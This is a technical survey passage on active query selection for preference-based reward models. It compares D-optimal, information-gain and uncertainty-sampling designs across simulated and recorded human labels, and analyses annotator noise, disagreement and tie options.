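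The active versions choose the query with the highest information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Suppose every model gives one query a 50% chance of either answer, while for another query half the models predict 10% and half predict 90%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so entropy sampling scores both queries equally, but the information gain is zero for the first and 0.53 bits for the second. In a linear model with a nearly normal posterior, this rule selects the same pairs as the sequential D-optimal rule, because the entropy of a normal distribution depends on the determinant of its covariance.

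The table shows the average log-likelihood of held-out labels over the course of learning. The last two columns give each version's score relative to active PreferenceEKF, using the differences Zhou and Biyik report.

| Method | Gain from active selection | p-value | Active version, relative score | Random version, relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 | 0 | −0.01 |
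| Last-layer MCMC | +0.03 | <0.001 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Ensemble | +0.12 | <0.001 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Laplace | +0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 | −0.23 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble, last-layer MCMC and the Laplace approximation. The ensemble gained most, but it also had more room to improve than last-layer MCMC or PreferenceEKF. Active selection did not help dropout, and the small gain for PreferenceEKF could be due to chance. The estimator mattered more than the choice of queries, since PreferenceEKF with random queries did better than an ensemble with actively chosen ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that their method overfits the first eight labels less, which gives it a head start.

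When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement between the models' predicted winners, or with entropy sampling, active selection no longer improved either of the two best methods. The differences in performance largely disappeared when they trained control policies on the learned rewards.

### Learning one user's taste in images

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) applies optimal design to a text-to-image model to learn what one user likes from as few questions as possible. In each episode, the method builds four prompts in parallel by adding words or phrases from a vocabulary of about 5,000. At each of six stages, Stable Diffusion renders the four partial prompts and the user picks the best image.

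The method designs prompts instead of choosing them from an existing pool. It assumes that the user is equally likely to pick any of the four images, much as the classical designs assume equal rewards, so it needs no guess at θ. Its transductive criterion is the average variance of the predicted differences between phrases of the same kind, such as two styles of lighting. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm minimises this variance in about ten minutes on one GPU.

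Most of the users were simulated. In the first experiment, each user's weights θ were the embedding of a sentence such as "An image with warm colors depicting bright sunshine", and answers were computed from the linear choice model, so the learner's assumptions about the user were correct by construction. The designed queries recovered θ more accurately than random ones for all three users, averaged over 25 runs.

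In the second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini received a description of a style and picked the image that matched it best. After 50 episodes, or 300 choices, the reward model fitted to designed queries predicted 60.4% of held-out choices, compared with 51.1% for random queries and 25% for guessing. The difference varied widely between the ten styles, from 28 percentage points in favor of designed queries for cyberpunk to 23 points against them for forest. Designed queries did worse than random ones in three styles. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference across the ten styles runs from about −3 to 21 points, so the average advantage could be due to chance.

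The test may also favour the design because each model was tested on held-out choices from its own method's episodes. The design deliberately makes the four images differ, and choices between very different images may be easier to predict. A fairer test would use the same choices for both models, as the first experiment did.

One human participant, who liked "foresty" images, took part in a preliminary study. Schacht and colleagues show the resulting images but do not measure how well either model predicted the participant's choices.

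### What a simulated annotator can test

Simulated annotators cost almost nothing, so researchers can repeat an experiment over many seeds, and they can check the estimated reward against the true one. When the labels come from the Bradley–Terry model itself, any difference between two selection rules must come from how well they estimate the reward, but the experiment cannot test whether people follow that model.

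A reward model used as the annotator is a tougher test, because its scores need not be linear in the learner's features. But it is still a neural network that processes text in much the same way as the learner's embedding model. It also applies the same standard to every pair, unlike a human annotator who gets tired or bored. Shen and colleagues also used the reward model to evaluate the results, so a learner that copied its mistakes would score better than one that avoided them.

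Zhou and Biyik also replaced their simulated labels with crowd-sourced human labels. All five methods predicted the held-out human labels poorly, and active selection did not beat random sampling for any of them. They attribute this to disagreement between annotators, which a model of a single annotator cannot represent. The experiment used only five seeds per task, but it shows that a gain with simulated labels may not carry over to human ones.

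Active selection can also amplify the biases of language models used as judges. Suppose the responses in each pair differ by z in a single feature, whose true weight is 0.25. Half the pairs have z = 1, and on these a judge picks the first response 8 percentage points too often. The other half have z = 4, and on these it picks the first response 2 points too rarely. Under uniform sampling, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to 0.25, because the fit multiplies each error by z and the two cancel. If a design labels only the pairs with z = 4, the estimate converges to 0.225.

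Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, address this by modeling the judge's deviations from human preferences with separate parameters. Their design counts only the information about the human reward that remains after also estimating those parameters. They tested it with 17 language model judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Every selection rule used the same final fitting method, which combined the judge's labels with varying numbers of human labels. Regret here measures how far the policy based on the fitted reward is from one based on a reward fitted to separate human labels.

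| Rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-opt | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' design | 1.99 | 58.3% |

D-opt had half the regret of random sampling even when the judges were biased, and accounting for the bias reduced its regret by another 19%. Entropy sampling did worse than collecting no new labels. However, D-opt predicted people's choices no better than random sampling (58.19% versus 58.22% accuracy).

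## Tests on recorded human preferences

A simulated annotator answers according to a model the experimenter chooses. To test a selection rule on people's answers, researchers must either pay for a new set of labels for each rule they compare or reuse labels that people have already given.

### How a replay works

In a replay, the experimenter takes a dataset of labelled pairs, sets some aside for testing and hides the labels on the rest. The selection rule picks pairs from the rest in batches, and the experimenter reveals their recorded labels instead of collecting new ones. After each batch, the experimenter refits the reward model and measures how often its predictions match the test labels.

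The revealed labels contain real mistakes and disagreements, which may not follow the logistic curve. If a rule favours pairs that people answer almost at random, its reward model will do badly in a replay, even if the rule looks good in theory.

A careless set-up can leak the hidden labels because many datasets store the preferred response first. If the program computes z as preferred minus rejected, the correct sign of every reward gap is positive, and a rule that depends on the predicted sign can identify the pairs the current model gets wrong. Rules based on p(1 − p), zzᵀ or |zᵀθ̂| avoid this problem because swapping the two responses leaves all three unchanged.

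Most recorded pairs have only one label, so a replay cannot test designs that send the same pair to several people, and the experimenter cannot resample the label noise. Repeating the experiment with new train-test splits shows how much the result depends on the split, but every run uses the same set of recorded labels, including the annotators' mistakes.

The held-out labels are noisy too, which hides part of any improvement. Suppose the labels are correct 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the model's. A reward model that is right on 80% of pairs then agrees with 65% of the labels, and one that is right on 90% agrees with 70%, so a real difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 5. If the two models disagree on a tenth of 2,000 test pairs, chance moves the measured difference by about 0.7 percentage points.

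A recorded dataset also limits which pairs a selection rule can choose. It often has one pair per prompt, while a developer who generates twelve responses to a prompt can choose among 66. If the responses' values on some feature are normally distributed, the pair that differs most on that feature has, on average, 5.6 times the squared difference of a random pair. A design replayed on one recorded pair per prompt can't make use of this. Replay also makes every rule produce the same reward model once it has used the whole pool. Finally, the annotators labeled an ordinary mix of pairs, so their labels don't show how well they would judge a long run of difficult ones.

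### Early selection by ensemble disagreement

The first deep learning systems trained on human preferences already chose their queries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's choices between short video clips to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. They trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. In tests with simulated answers, this rule led to worse performance than random queries on some tasks.

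In their 2022 test on language reward models, described earlier, Gleave and Irving also found no gain over random choice. Their ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that responses given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But calibration does not show where another label would help, because a predicted 50% can simply mean that people disagree.

Even with good features, a small ensemble measures uncertainty poorly. Suppose five reward models share fixed features and differ only in their final weights. The covariance of five weight vectors has rank at most four, so the models' disagreement covers at most four directions. With 100 features, the models can agree about a pair even when the labels provide no information about its direction. The prediction variance zᵀH⁻¹z/n covers all 100 directions and needs only one fitted model.

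Later work mostly kept the language model's embedding fixed and computed the uncertainty from a formula. Zhou and Biyik trained the ensemble members separately, which helped only with simulated answers.

### A replay on Anthropic's data

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, tested query-selection rules on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose between two responses to the same conversation. They computed features with a frozen Gemma 2 model and trained only a linear reward on those features, so the experiment matches the theory except for the human labels. Each rule selected batches of 50 pairs, and they averaged the results over 50 runs with different train-test splits.

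Their greedy rule, which combines a pair's confidence width with its estimated gap, had higher held-out accuracy throughout than random sampling, uncertainty sampling, APO, greedy D-optimal design and selective sampling. Selective sampling goes through the pool in random order and queries the first pair whose lower confidence bound is below 0.1. They show the accuracies only as curves and don't state how large any gain was or how many labels were saved.

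Selective sampling had the leak described above because the program computed z as preferred minus rejected. A pair always met the condition for a query when the model's ordering contradicted the recorded label. This may have hurt the rule instead of helping it, since such pairs include the annotators' mistakes.

D-optimal design did well early on but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually performed nearly as well as the greedy rule. It started slowly because, with few labels, θ̂ is mostly noise, and the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps tend to be those with short feature differences, which carry little information. Once θ̂ is fairly accurate, a small predicted gap is a better sign that the pair's order is uncertain, and labels on such pairs can correct the remaining errors.

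Zhao and Jun say the D-optimal rule stalled because it is non-adaptive and "does not use any of the label information it collects". But their formula for the rule includes p(1 − p) computed from the current θ̂, which depends on the labels, so the rule was adaptive if the program followed that formula. Their more general objection, that the D-criterion ignores where the confidence intervals lie, applies either way.

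A wrong reward model can also cause a stall. Suppose people prefer longer answers, but with diminishing returns, so that one extra unit of length adds 0.6 to the reward and four extra units add 1.0. A D-optimal design favours pairs that differ by four units, and a linear fit to those labels gives length a weight of 0.25. If one response is a unit longer and the other has a second advantage worth 0.4, the longer response is better by 0.2, but the fitted reward scores it 0.15 lower. More labels on pairs that differ by four units will not correct this mistake. Uniform sampling would include pairs with small length differences as often as the test set does. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from Zhao and Jun's.

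The greedy rule's confidence width works here as a heuristic that favours poorly measured pairs at first and near-ties later. The rule's success does not confirm the theory behind the width, because the underlying bound requires far more labels than the dataset contains. The experiment used the smallest version of Gemma 2, which has 2,304 features, and with that many the bound requires at least 2.4 billion labels.

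### Choosing the best of eight responses

Zhao and Jun also tested whether the fitted rewards pick better responses. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they generated eight responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used each fitted reward model to choose one. Two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored the choices. Every rule was tested on the same responses, so random variation in generation did not favour any rule.

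The measure is

(greedy rule's score − other rule's score) / (other rule's score − score of a random response).

If a reward trained on randomly chosen pairs raises the average score by 0.20 over picking a response at random, and a reward trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule raises it by 0.22, the improvement is 10%. When the scores are roughly normal, each gain is proportional to the correlation between the fitted reward and the judge's scores among responses to the same prompt, so a 10% improvement could mean a correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.30.

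The greedy rule outperformed all five alternatives at three label budgets and with both judges, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage was largest over selective sampling. The gain over D-optimal design was small, even though the greedy rule was built to correct that design's supposed weakness. The test also depends on the two judges, whose preferences may differ from those of the people who labelled the training pairs.

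A separate simulation tested the round-based algorithm that the theorems cover. The pool had 60 easy pairs pointing in different directions and 40 near-ties that all shared one other direction. With 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm determined the sign of more reward gaps than the five alternatives did, judged by an estimated confidence width. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it used its labels on the near-ties, which give little information about other directions, and left the easy pairs with wide intervals. In the Anthropic data, near-ties presumably point in many directions, so labels on them also help to order other pairs.

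### Real pairs with simulated answers

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* uses real questions and answers but draws new labels from a model. For each dataset, the experimenters fitted θ to the recorded preferences, then simulated an annotator with those weights. This keeps the uneven spread of real feature differences and allows repeated labels. But the simulated preferences depend only on the learner's features, so the test leaves out anything people care about that those features miss.

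One pool had 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset with two answers each. The experimenters embedded each question and answer, reduced each embedding to six numbers by a random projection, and multiplied each of the question's numbers by each of the answer's to get 36 features. The other pool had 2,000 questions from Nectar with five answers each, and used 100 features. GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar, so the Nectar annotator's weights describe a language model's preferences, while the weights for Anthropic's data come from human choices.

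Each method was scored by the number of pairs it ordered wrongly per question, averaged over 100 runs. On Anthropic's questions, the D-optimal method Dope did as well with 300 labels as the best of uniform sampling, APO and a simpler design did with 1,000. On Nectar, Dope matched APO's 500-ranking result with 150 rankings, and uniform sampling did worse than APO. In a fully synthetic test with 400 questions and four answers each, Dope did as well with 60 rankings as the closest alternatives did with 100.

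The choice of features may explain part of these savings. Multiplying two embeddings produces a few very long feature differences, and a D-optimal design gives these more weight. If the six question numbers and the six differences between answer numbers are independent and normal, the largest prediction variance among 2,000 pairs under uniform sampling is about seven times the D-optimal value. If the 36 features were themselves normal, it would be only about twice that value. By the earlier argument, the same ratio limits how far a design based on V can reduce the average variance. A developer who uses the language model's last layer directly may therefore have less to gain.

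The experimenters also tested whether adapting to labels would improve Dope, which chooses queries using V and ignores the labels. The simulation had two answers per question and a budget of 500 labels. The adaptive versions first followed Dope, then estimated θ and collected the remaining labels using the D-optimal design for that estimate.

| Design | Largest prediction error | Pairs ordered wrongly |
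|---|---|---|
| D-optimal for the true θ | 9.2 | 9.2% |
| Dope, based on V | 15.8 | 10.7% |
| Estimate θ after 400 labels | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| Estimate θ after 300 labels | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Estimate θ after 200 labels | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Estimate θ after 100 labels | 100.4 | 14.2% |

Knowing θ would help, but estimating it from 100 labels made the results worse. With fewer than three labels per feature, a logistic fit tends to exaggerate the reward gaps, so the design avoids pairs whose outcomes are less certain than the fit predicts. The later estimates ordered about as many pairs correctly as Dope did. Shen and colleagues found that including p(1 − p) helped, but they updated their predictions after every batch, which can correct a poor early estimate.

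### Designs for direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so a design for it must start from the policy. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that the log-probability of a response is linear in the last layer's features, apart from a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, and the first response wins with probability

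p = σ(β(zᵀθ − b)),

where θ is now the policy's weights, β is the KL penalty weight, and b is the difference between the starting model's log-probabilities for the two responses. The Fisher information from one label is β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Before training, zᵀθ equals b and every p is one half, so the first choices depend only on z.

ADPO greedily picks the pair that most increases the determinant, refits the policy to the labels collected so far, and never picks the same pair twice. ADPO+ chooses pairs using an estimate that relies on recorded labels for the whole dataset, so it saves no annotation. It is meant to save computation by training on fewer pairs.

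Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in β(zᵀθ − b) shrinks like d/√n even with one label per pair. The proof assumes that no pair in the dataset, including those already labelled, ever has a prediction variance more than a constant times that of the next pair chosen. The earlier 999:1 pool violates this assumption. Once the odd pair has received its single label, its variance stays the same while the common pairs' variances keep falling, so the ratio grows in proportion to n and the bound stops shrinking.

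The first test used differences between image features from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, with 65,536 pairs and 384 features. A fitted logistic model supplied the answers. On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to match the maximum error of uniform sampling after 32,768 pairs, and fewer than 16,384 to match that of APO. ADPO, which does not use labels in advance, never had a larger maximum error than uniform sampling, APO or a rule that picks the pairs with the widest predicted gaps. It beat all three on average error and ordering only at larger budgets.

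The test with language models used Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 on 5,000 pairs from Nectar, whose labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. ADPO+ had the best log-likelihood and the largest average margin between preferred and rejected responses. At larger budgets, ADPO was one of the three best of the five methods. Accuracy showed no clear trend, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to the many pairs in which the two responses are similar in quality.

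These measures give little evidence that ADPO would save labels. The accuracy formula averages over all 5,000 pairs, and at the largest budget of 4,096 labels, 82% of those pairs were used for training. The margin is also an unreliable measure of quality, because doubling every predicted gap doubles the margin without changing the order of any pair. *ActiveDPO*, which drops the linear assumption, reports better results than existing methods across several models and real-world preference datasets.

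### Label savings at equal performance

The table compares how many labels, rankings or training pairs each method needed to reach the same performance.

| Test | Source of the answers | Design | Alternative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dope, Anthropic questions | Model fitted to human labels | 300 | 1,000 (uniform sampling, APO) | 70% |
| Dope, Nectar questions | Model fitted to GPT-4 rankings | 150 | 500 (APO) | 70% |
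| Dope, synthetic questions | Model with random weights | 60 | 100 (uniform sampling, APO) | 40% |
| ADPO+, CIFAR-10 | Model fitted to image classes | Under 8,192 | 32,768 (uniform sampling) | Over 75% of training pairs, no labels |
| Greedy rule, Anthropic pairs | Recorded human labels | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Every stated reduction comes from simulated answers. Zhao and Jun's replay used people's own labels, but it supports only a ranking of the rules, not a percentage reduction. The reductions for Dope also apply only at the lowest error that the alternatives reached, and they could be larger or smaller for a developer with a smaller budget or a stricter target.

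## Near-tie pairs and unreliable human labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a near-tie is almost a coin toss, yet for a given feature difference it carries the most Fisher information. A reward model learns from how often each response wins over many labels, and that frequency is most sensitive to the reward gap when the gap is small. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.1 raises the win probability by 2.5 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 3.1 adds only 0.4. Labels also vary more at a gap of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.50 compared with 0.21 at a gap of 3, but this difference is too small to offset the nearly sixfold difference in sensitivity.

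The argument assumes that annotators follow the logistic curve however close the responses are, but real annotators make other mistakes too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise and unclear instructions among the factors that affect people's judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak preferences from absent ones. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. Someone who has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it provides no information, and the logistic model does not distinguish between these two people. If such empty answers are more common on near-ties, a design that favours near-ties will tend to select the pairs with the worst labels. Marketing researchers raised the same doubt about utility balance.

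### Information under label flips

Suppose an annotator judges a pair according to the model but records the opposite answer with probability f. Someone who guesses on 40% of pairs has f = 0.2, because half of the guesses match the answer they would have given anyway. The first response then wins with probability

q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p.

The information in a win-or-lose label is the squared slope of its win probability divided by its variance. As the reward gap changes, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), and q changes 1 − 2f times as fast. The number that multiplies zzᵀ is therefore

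(1 − 2f)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)),

which reduces to p(1 − p) when f = 0. The table gives its value for two kinds of noise, treating each pair's flip rate as known.

| Reward gap | No flips | 20% flips on every pair | 40% flips at a tie, halving with each unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

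If every label flips with probability 0.2, a tied pair keeps 36% of its information, while a pair with a reward gap of 2 keeps only 19%. Uniform label noise therefore makes near-ties more attractive relative to other pairs. Wide pairs lose more because the size of the gap is estimated from how rarely the worse response wins, and flips obscure that rate. At a gap of 2, flips raise the worse response's recorded win rate from 12% to 27%, and about two thirds of the wins recorded at the higher rate are errors.

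In the last column, a tie keeps 4% of its information, and the best pairs in the table have a gap of 1. A designer who knows only the average error rate cannot tell which column applies.

Flips also bias an ordinary logistic fit, which ignores them and so underestimates the weights. Each weight shrinks by a factor that depends on which pairs the annotators labelled, so the ranking of the weights can change. Suppose feature A has a true weight of 0.2 and annotators see pairs that differ by 1 in A, while feature B has a true weight of 0.15 and they see pairs that differ by 20 in B. With the flip rates in the last column, the fit converges to 0.06 for A and 0.11 for B, which reverses their order.

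### How often people agree on close pairs

The Bradley–Terry model predicts low agreement on close pairs, so low agreement alone is not evidence of extra error. If each label favors the higher-reward option with probability p, two independent labels on the same pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% at a tie, 61% at a reward gap of 1, 79% at 2 and 91% at 3.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeat their own choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT and rated one "slightly better" or "much better", or said the two were about the same. Three days later, ten people judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings. They chose the same answer for 17 of the 29 pairs with a slight preference (58.6%) and 34 of the 46 with a strong one (73.9%).

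The Bradley–Terry model would produce these rates without any flips if the gaps were about 0.9 and 1.7. The overall rate of 68% fits both a gap of 1.4 with no flips and firm preferences with 20% flips, so repeat agreement alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The sample is also small, so the 15-point difference between slight and strong preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors.

Because of this inconsistency, the researchers trained their reward model only on the strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 cases in which a participant preferred one option. If the slight preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, this discarded the more informative labels. A slight preference with a reward gap of 0.9 carries about 1.6 times as much information as a strong one with a gap of 1.7, given feature differences of equal length. The filter makes more sense for test pairs, where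 noisy labels make real differences between reward models harder to detect.

Other datasets estimate the gap with an automated judge. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared AI systems' attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. When people picked a side, the judge's scores matched their choice 72.4% of the time overall, but only 46.7% in the 306 cases where the scores differed by less than 2 points, which is within sampling error of chance. But the judge's margin is only a rough measure of the gap, so people may have had a clear preference on some pairs that the judge scored closely.

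When annotators may declare a tie, many of their disagreements are about whether there is a winner. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six annotators compare 120 pairs of answers and excluded the one who agreed least with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a choice of one answer. When two annotators both chose an answer, their average Cohen's κ was 0.68 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which corresponds to 84% agreement if the two sides are equally common. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two annotators agreed on 70.6% of 350 image pairs. Their ties were mostly on pairs where the automated judges' scores were close, and many of these ties would have become guesses if the annotators had been forced to choose.

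### Error or differing values

People can also disagree because they want different things. Asking the same person the same question twice helps distinguish such differences from error, as three simple cases show.

| What produces the labels | Agreement when one person answers twice | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone prefers the same response, with 20% flips | 68% | 68% |
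| Half the people firmly prefer each response | 100% | 50% |

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgements on each of 500 response pairs for open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Annotators were widely split on many pairs. Each of a pair's 25 labels comes from a different person, so a split could mean either that people were indifferent or that they firmly disagreed. Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models' scores correlate less with human ratings on pairs of similar quality and on disputed pairs. Restricting data to a narrow range of quality lowers almost any correlation, which explains part of that drop.

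Some disagreement between annotators is plainly error. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its annotation instructions, the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons rose from 63% to 75%. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes disagreement that better instructions would not resolve, in which mental health experts rated the safety of AI responses differently because they held different clinical philosophies. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind of disagreement noise and the second signal, and recommends working out where a task falls between them before deciding how to treat its labels.

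Errors also may not cancel out, and a symmetric flip rate cannot represent errors that lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets in which people gave ratings instead of comparing pairs. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also point out that repeated questions have a limit, because two annotators may each answer consistently and still disagree if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

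Strong disagreement between users is a particular problem for designs that favour near-ties. Suppose half of users strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones. A reward model with a single set of weights fits a weight near zero for length, so it predicts a near-tie for any pair that differs only in length, even when the difference is large. The design keeps sending such pairs to annotators, and the extra labels give a more precise estimate of an average preference that no user holds.

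### Selection rules with noisy labels

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested whether label noise on hard cases ruins uncertainty sampling. The experiment used three tabular classification tasks (breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals), so each label gave the class of one item rather than a preference. Every run started with 20 correct labels, then added 100 labels in batches of five, with average flip rates from 0 to 30%. In one version, all the added labels were equally likely to flip. In the other, labels on hard cases flipped more often, but always less than 45% of the time.

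With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), averaged over the learning curve. It still led on average on all three tasks with up to 30% noise. On the tumour data, noise concentrated on hard cases reduced the lead by about one point more than evenly spread noise did, at six of the eight noise rates. Concentrating the noise had no clear effect on the other two tasks.

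On the telescope data with clean labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, which measures how well the scores rank items, by 2.2 points. The drop matters for reward models because they must rank items well as well as make good yes-or-no decisions.

Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, got a much worse result for uncertainty sampling, which did worse than random sampling on four of five datasets when they assigned simulated labellers at random. On spam detection, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for random sampling.

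The two studies simulated errors differently, which probably explains much of the conflict. Uy used a separate model to determine which cases were hard, so a case that was uncertain for the learner could still be easy for the annotator. Ahadi and colleagues tied errors to the learner's own uncertainty. In their main simulation, a label was always wrong if that uncertainty, measured as entropy, times the labeller's error rate was at least 0.2. With two classes, any labeller with an accuracy below about 71% therefore mislabels every case where the learner assigns both classes equal probability. Guessing would mislabel only about half of these cases, so a rule that selects them is bound to perform poorly in this simulation.

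Their own method sends the most uncertain cases to the most accurate labellers and rejects any case whose expected noise exceeds a limit. In the same simulation, it scored highest on four of the five datasets. They also tested it on music clips labelled by 44 crowd workers and used a fitted noise model to fill in the many missing labels. On this data, uncertainty sampling with the same assignment rule scored 0.690 and the full method scored 0.682, so the noise limit did not help.

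*Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) studied pairwise comparisons directly. In one dataset, 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi from a menu of 100, which yields 225,000 comparisons. For each pair a selection rule requested, the program drew one of the recorded answers at random. Uncertainty sampling did about as well as the best methods when answers were simulated from the Bradley–Terry model. On the sushi data, it performed progressively worse as the budget grew because it kept returning to a small set of hard pairs. Replaying recorded answers may have contributed to this decline, since repeated draws from the same few answers soon stop adding information.

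A simpler rule, which compared each item only with its neighbours in the current ranking, was tested on a larger dataset of 6,120 animated images that people had compared by how well they expressed happiness. After a million comparisons, its ranking error was more than five times that of random sampling. This is probably because comparing only neighbours links the images in something close to a chain, along which errors accumulate. Human error cannot be the cause, because Maystre and Grossglauser simulated the answers from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to people's choices.

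Repeatedly sorting the images worked much better. Quicksort compares every item with one randomly chosen item, splits the list in two, and repeats the process within each part. Its early comparisons often span wide gaps, so it connects distant parts of the ranking before ordering items that are nearly tied. After a million comparisons, random sampling had a 14% larger error than Quicksort. Mergesort needed about half as many comparisons as random sampling to reach any given error.

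### Easy questions and uncertain decisions

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) argue that a learner should avoid questions people find hard to answer. In their example, a household robot asks whether its user would prefer it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the plausible speeds in half, but the user cannot see the difference. They mainly criticise volume removal, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. They prove that showing two identical options is always optimal under this rule, although the answer reveals nothing. A Fisher information design avoids this extreme case because identical options have z = 0.

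They replace volume removal with information gain, which Zhou and Biyik also used. Information gain favours questions whose answers the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

In a study with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and, on the simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The study did not test uniformly random questions, so it does not measure an advantage over them. In separate simulations, information gain led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

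Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, appear to argue the opposite. They consider an observer who watches an official decide whether to quarantine travellers. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so that decision says nothing about how the official weighs public health against personal freedom. A traveller with some symptoms and no test is more revealing. The official quarantines anyone whose probability of illness exceeds a threshold c, and the value of c expresses the trade-off. To estimate c to within ε, the observer needs a number of decisions proportional to

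1/(p_c ε),

where p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. If every case is obvious, p_c is zero and no number of decisions reveals c.

Quarantine and release have the same expected cost at the threshold, so the most revealing decisions are near-ties. But the official is unsure only about the facts, and in the basic model always chooses correctly, even in close cases. This is why the number of decisions needed grows as 1/ε, rather than the 1/ε² it would be if labels followed the logistic curve. Laidlaw and Russell also allow for officials who systematically ignore some of the evidence, but not for random errors in close cases.

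The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because an easy question is different from an obvious one, which everyone answers the same way. Each person can answer an easy question confidently, even though people with different preferences answer it differently. Both papers favour questions on which plausible values of θ predict different answers. They still disagree about whether people can answer reliably when the options are close, which is an empirical question.

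The answer matters most late in learning, when the reward model already predicts every pair that annotators find clear and only close pairs remain informative. A developer with a small budget may never reach that stage.

### Repeated labels, tie options and other remedies

Uy suggests repeated labels, expert review and noise-aware selection rules when uncertain items may receive bad labels. Repeated labels help less if the developer reduces them to a majority vote. Three separate labels on a tied pair carry three times the information of one, but their majority vote keeps 75% of that total because it doesn't record whether the result was 3–0 or 2–1. At a reward gap of 2, the vote keeps 37% of the three labels' information. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids this loss by recording the fraction of annotators who preferred each response.

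Repeats are more valuable for measuring the noise. Suppose a reward model fitted to other pairs predicts that one response should win 73% of the time, and it wins only 58% of many repeated labels. Solving the formula for q gives a flip rate of

f = (p − q)/(2p − 1) = 0.15/0.46,

or about 33%. The calculation fails at an exact tie, where flips do not change the win rate, so the developer must extrapolate from pairs that are close but not tied. It also assumes that the reward model is right about the gap. A missing feature would produce the same shortfall.

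If the developer has an estimate of the flip rate, they can replace p(1 − p) in the design with the noisy version above. The fit should use the same flip rate, or the uneven shrinkage remains. However, the log-likelihood with flips may have several peaks, so an optimiser can stop at the wrong one.

A tie option lets annotators report that they see no difference. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold δ. If u is the first response's reward minus the second's, the annotator picks the first with probability σ(u − δ), picks the second with probability σ(−u − δ), and otherwise answers "about equal". With δ = 1, which they use in their simulations, annotators call 46% of exact ties equal.

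| Reward gap | Information, forced choice | Information with a tie option (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

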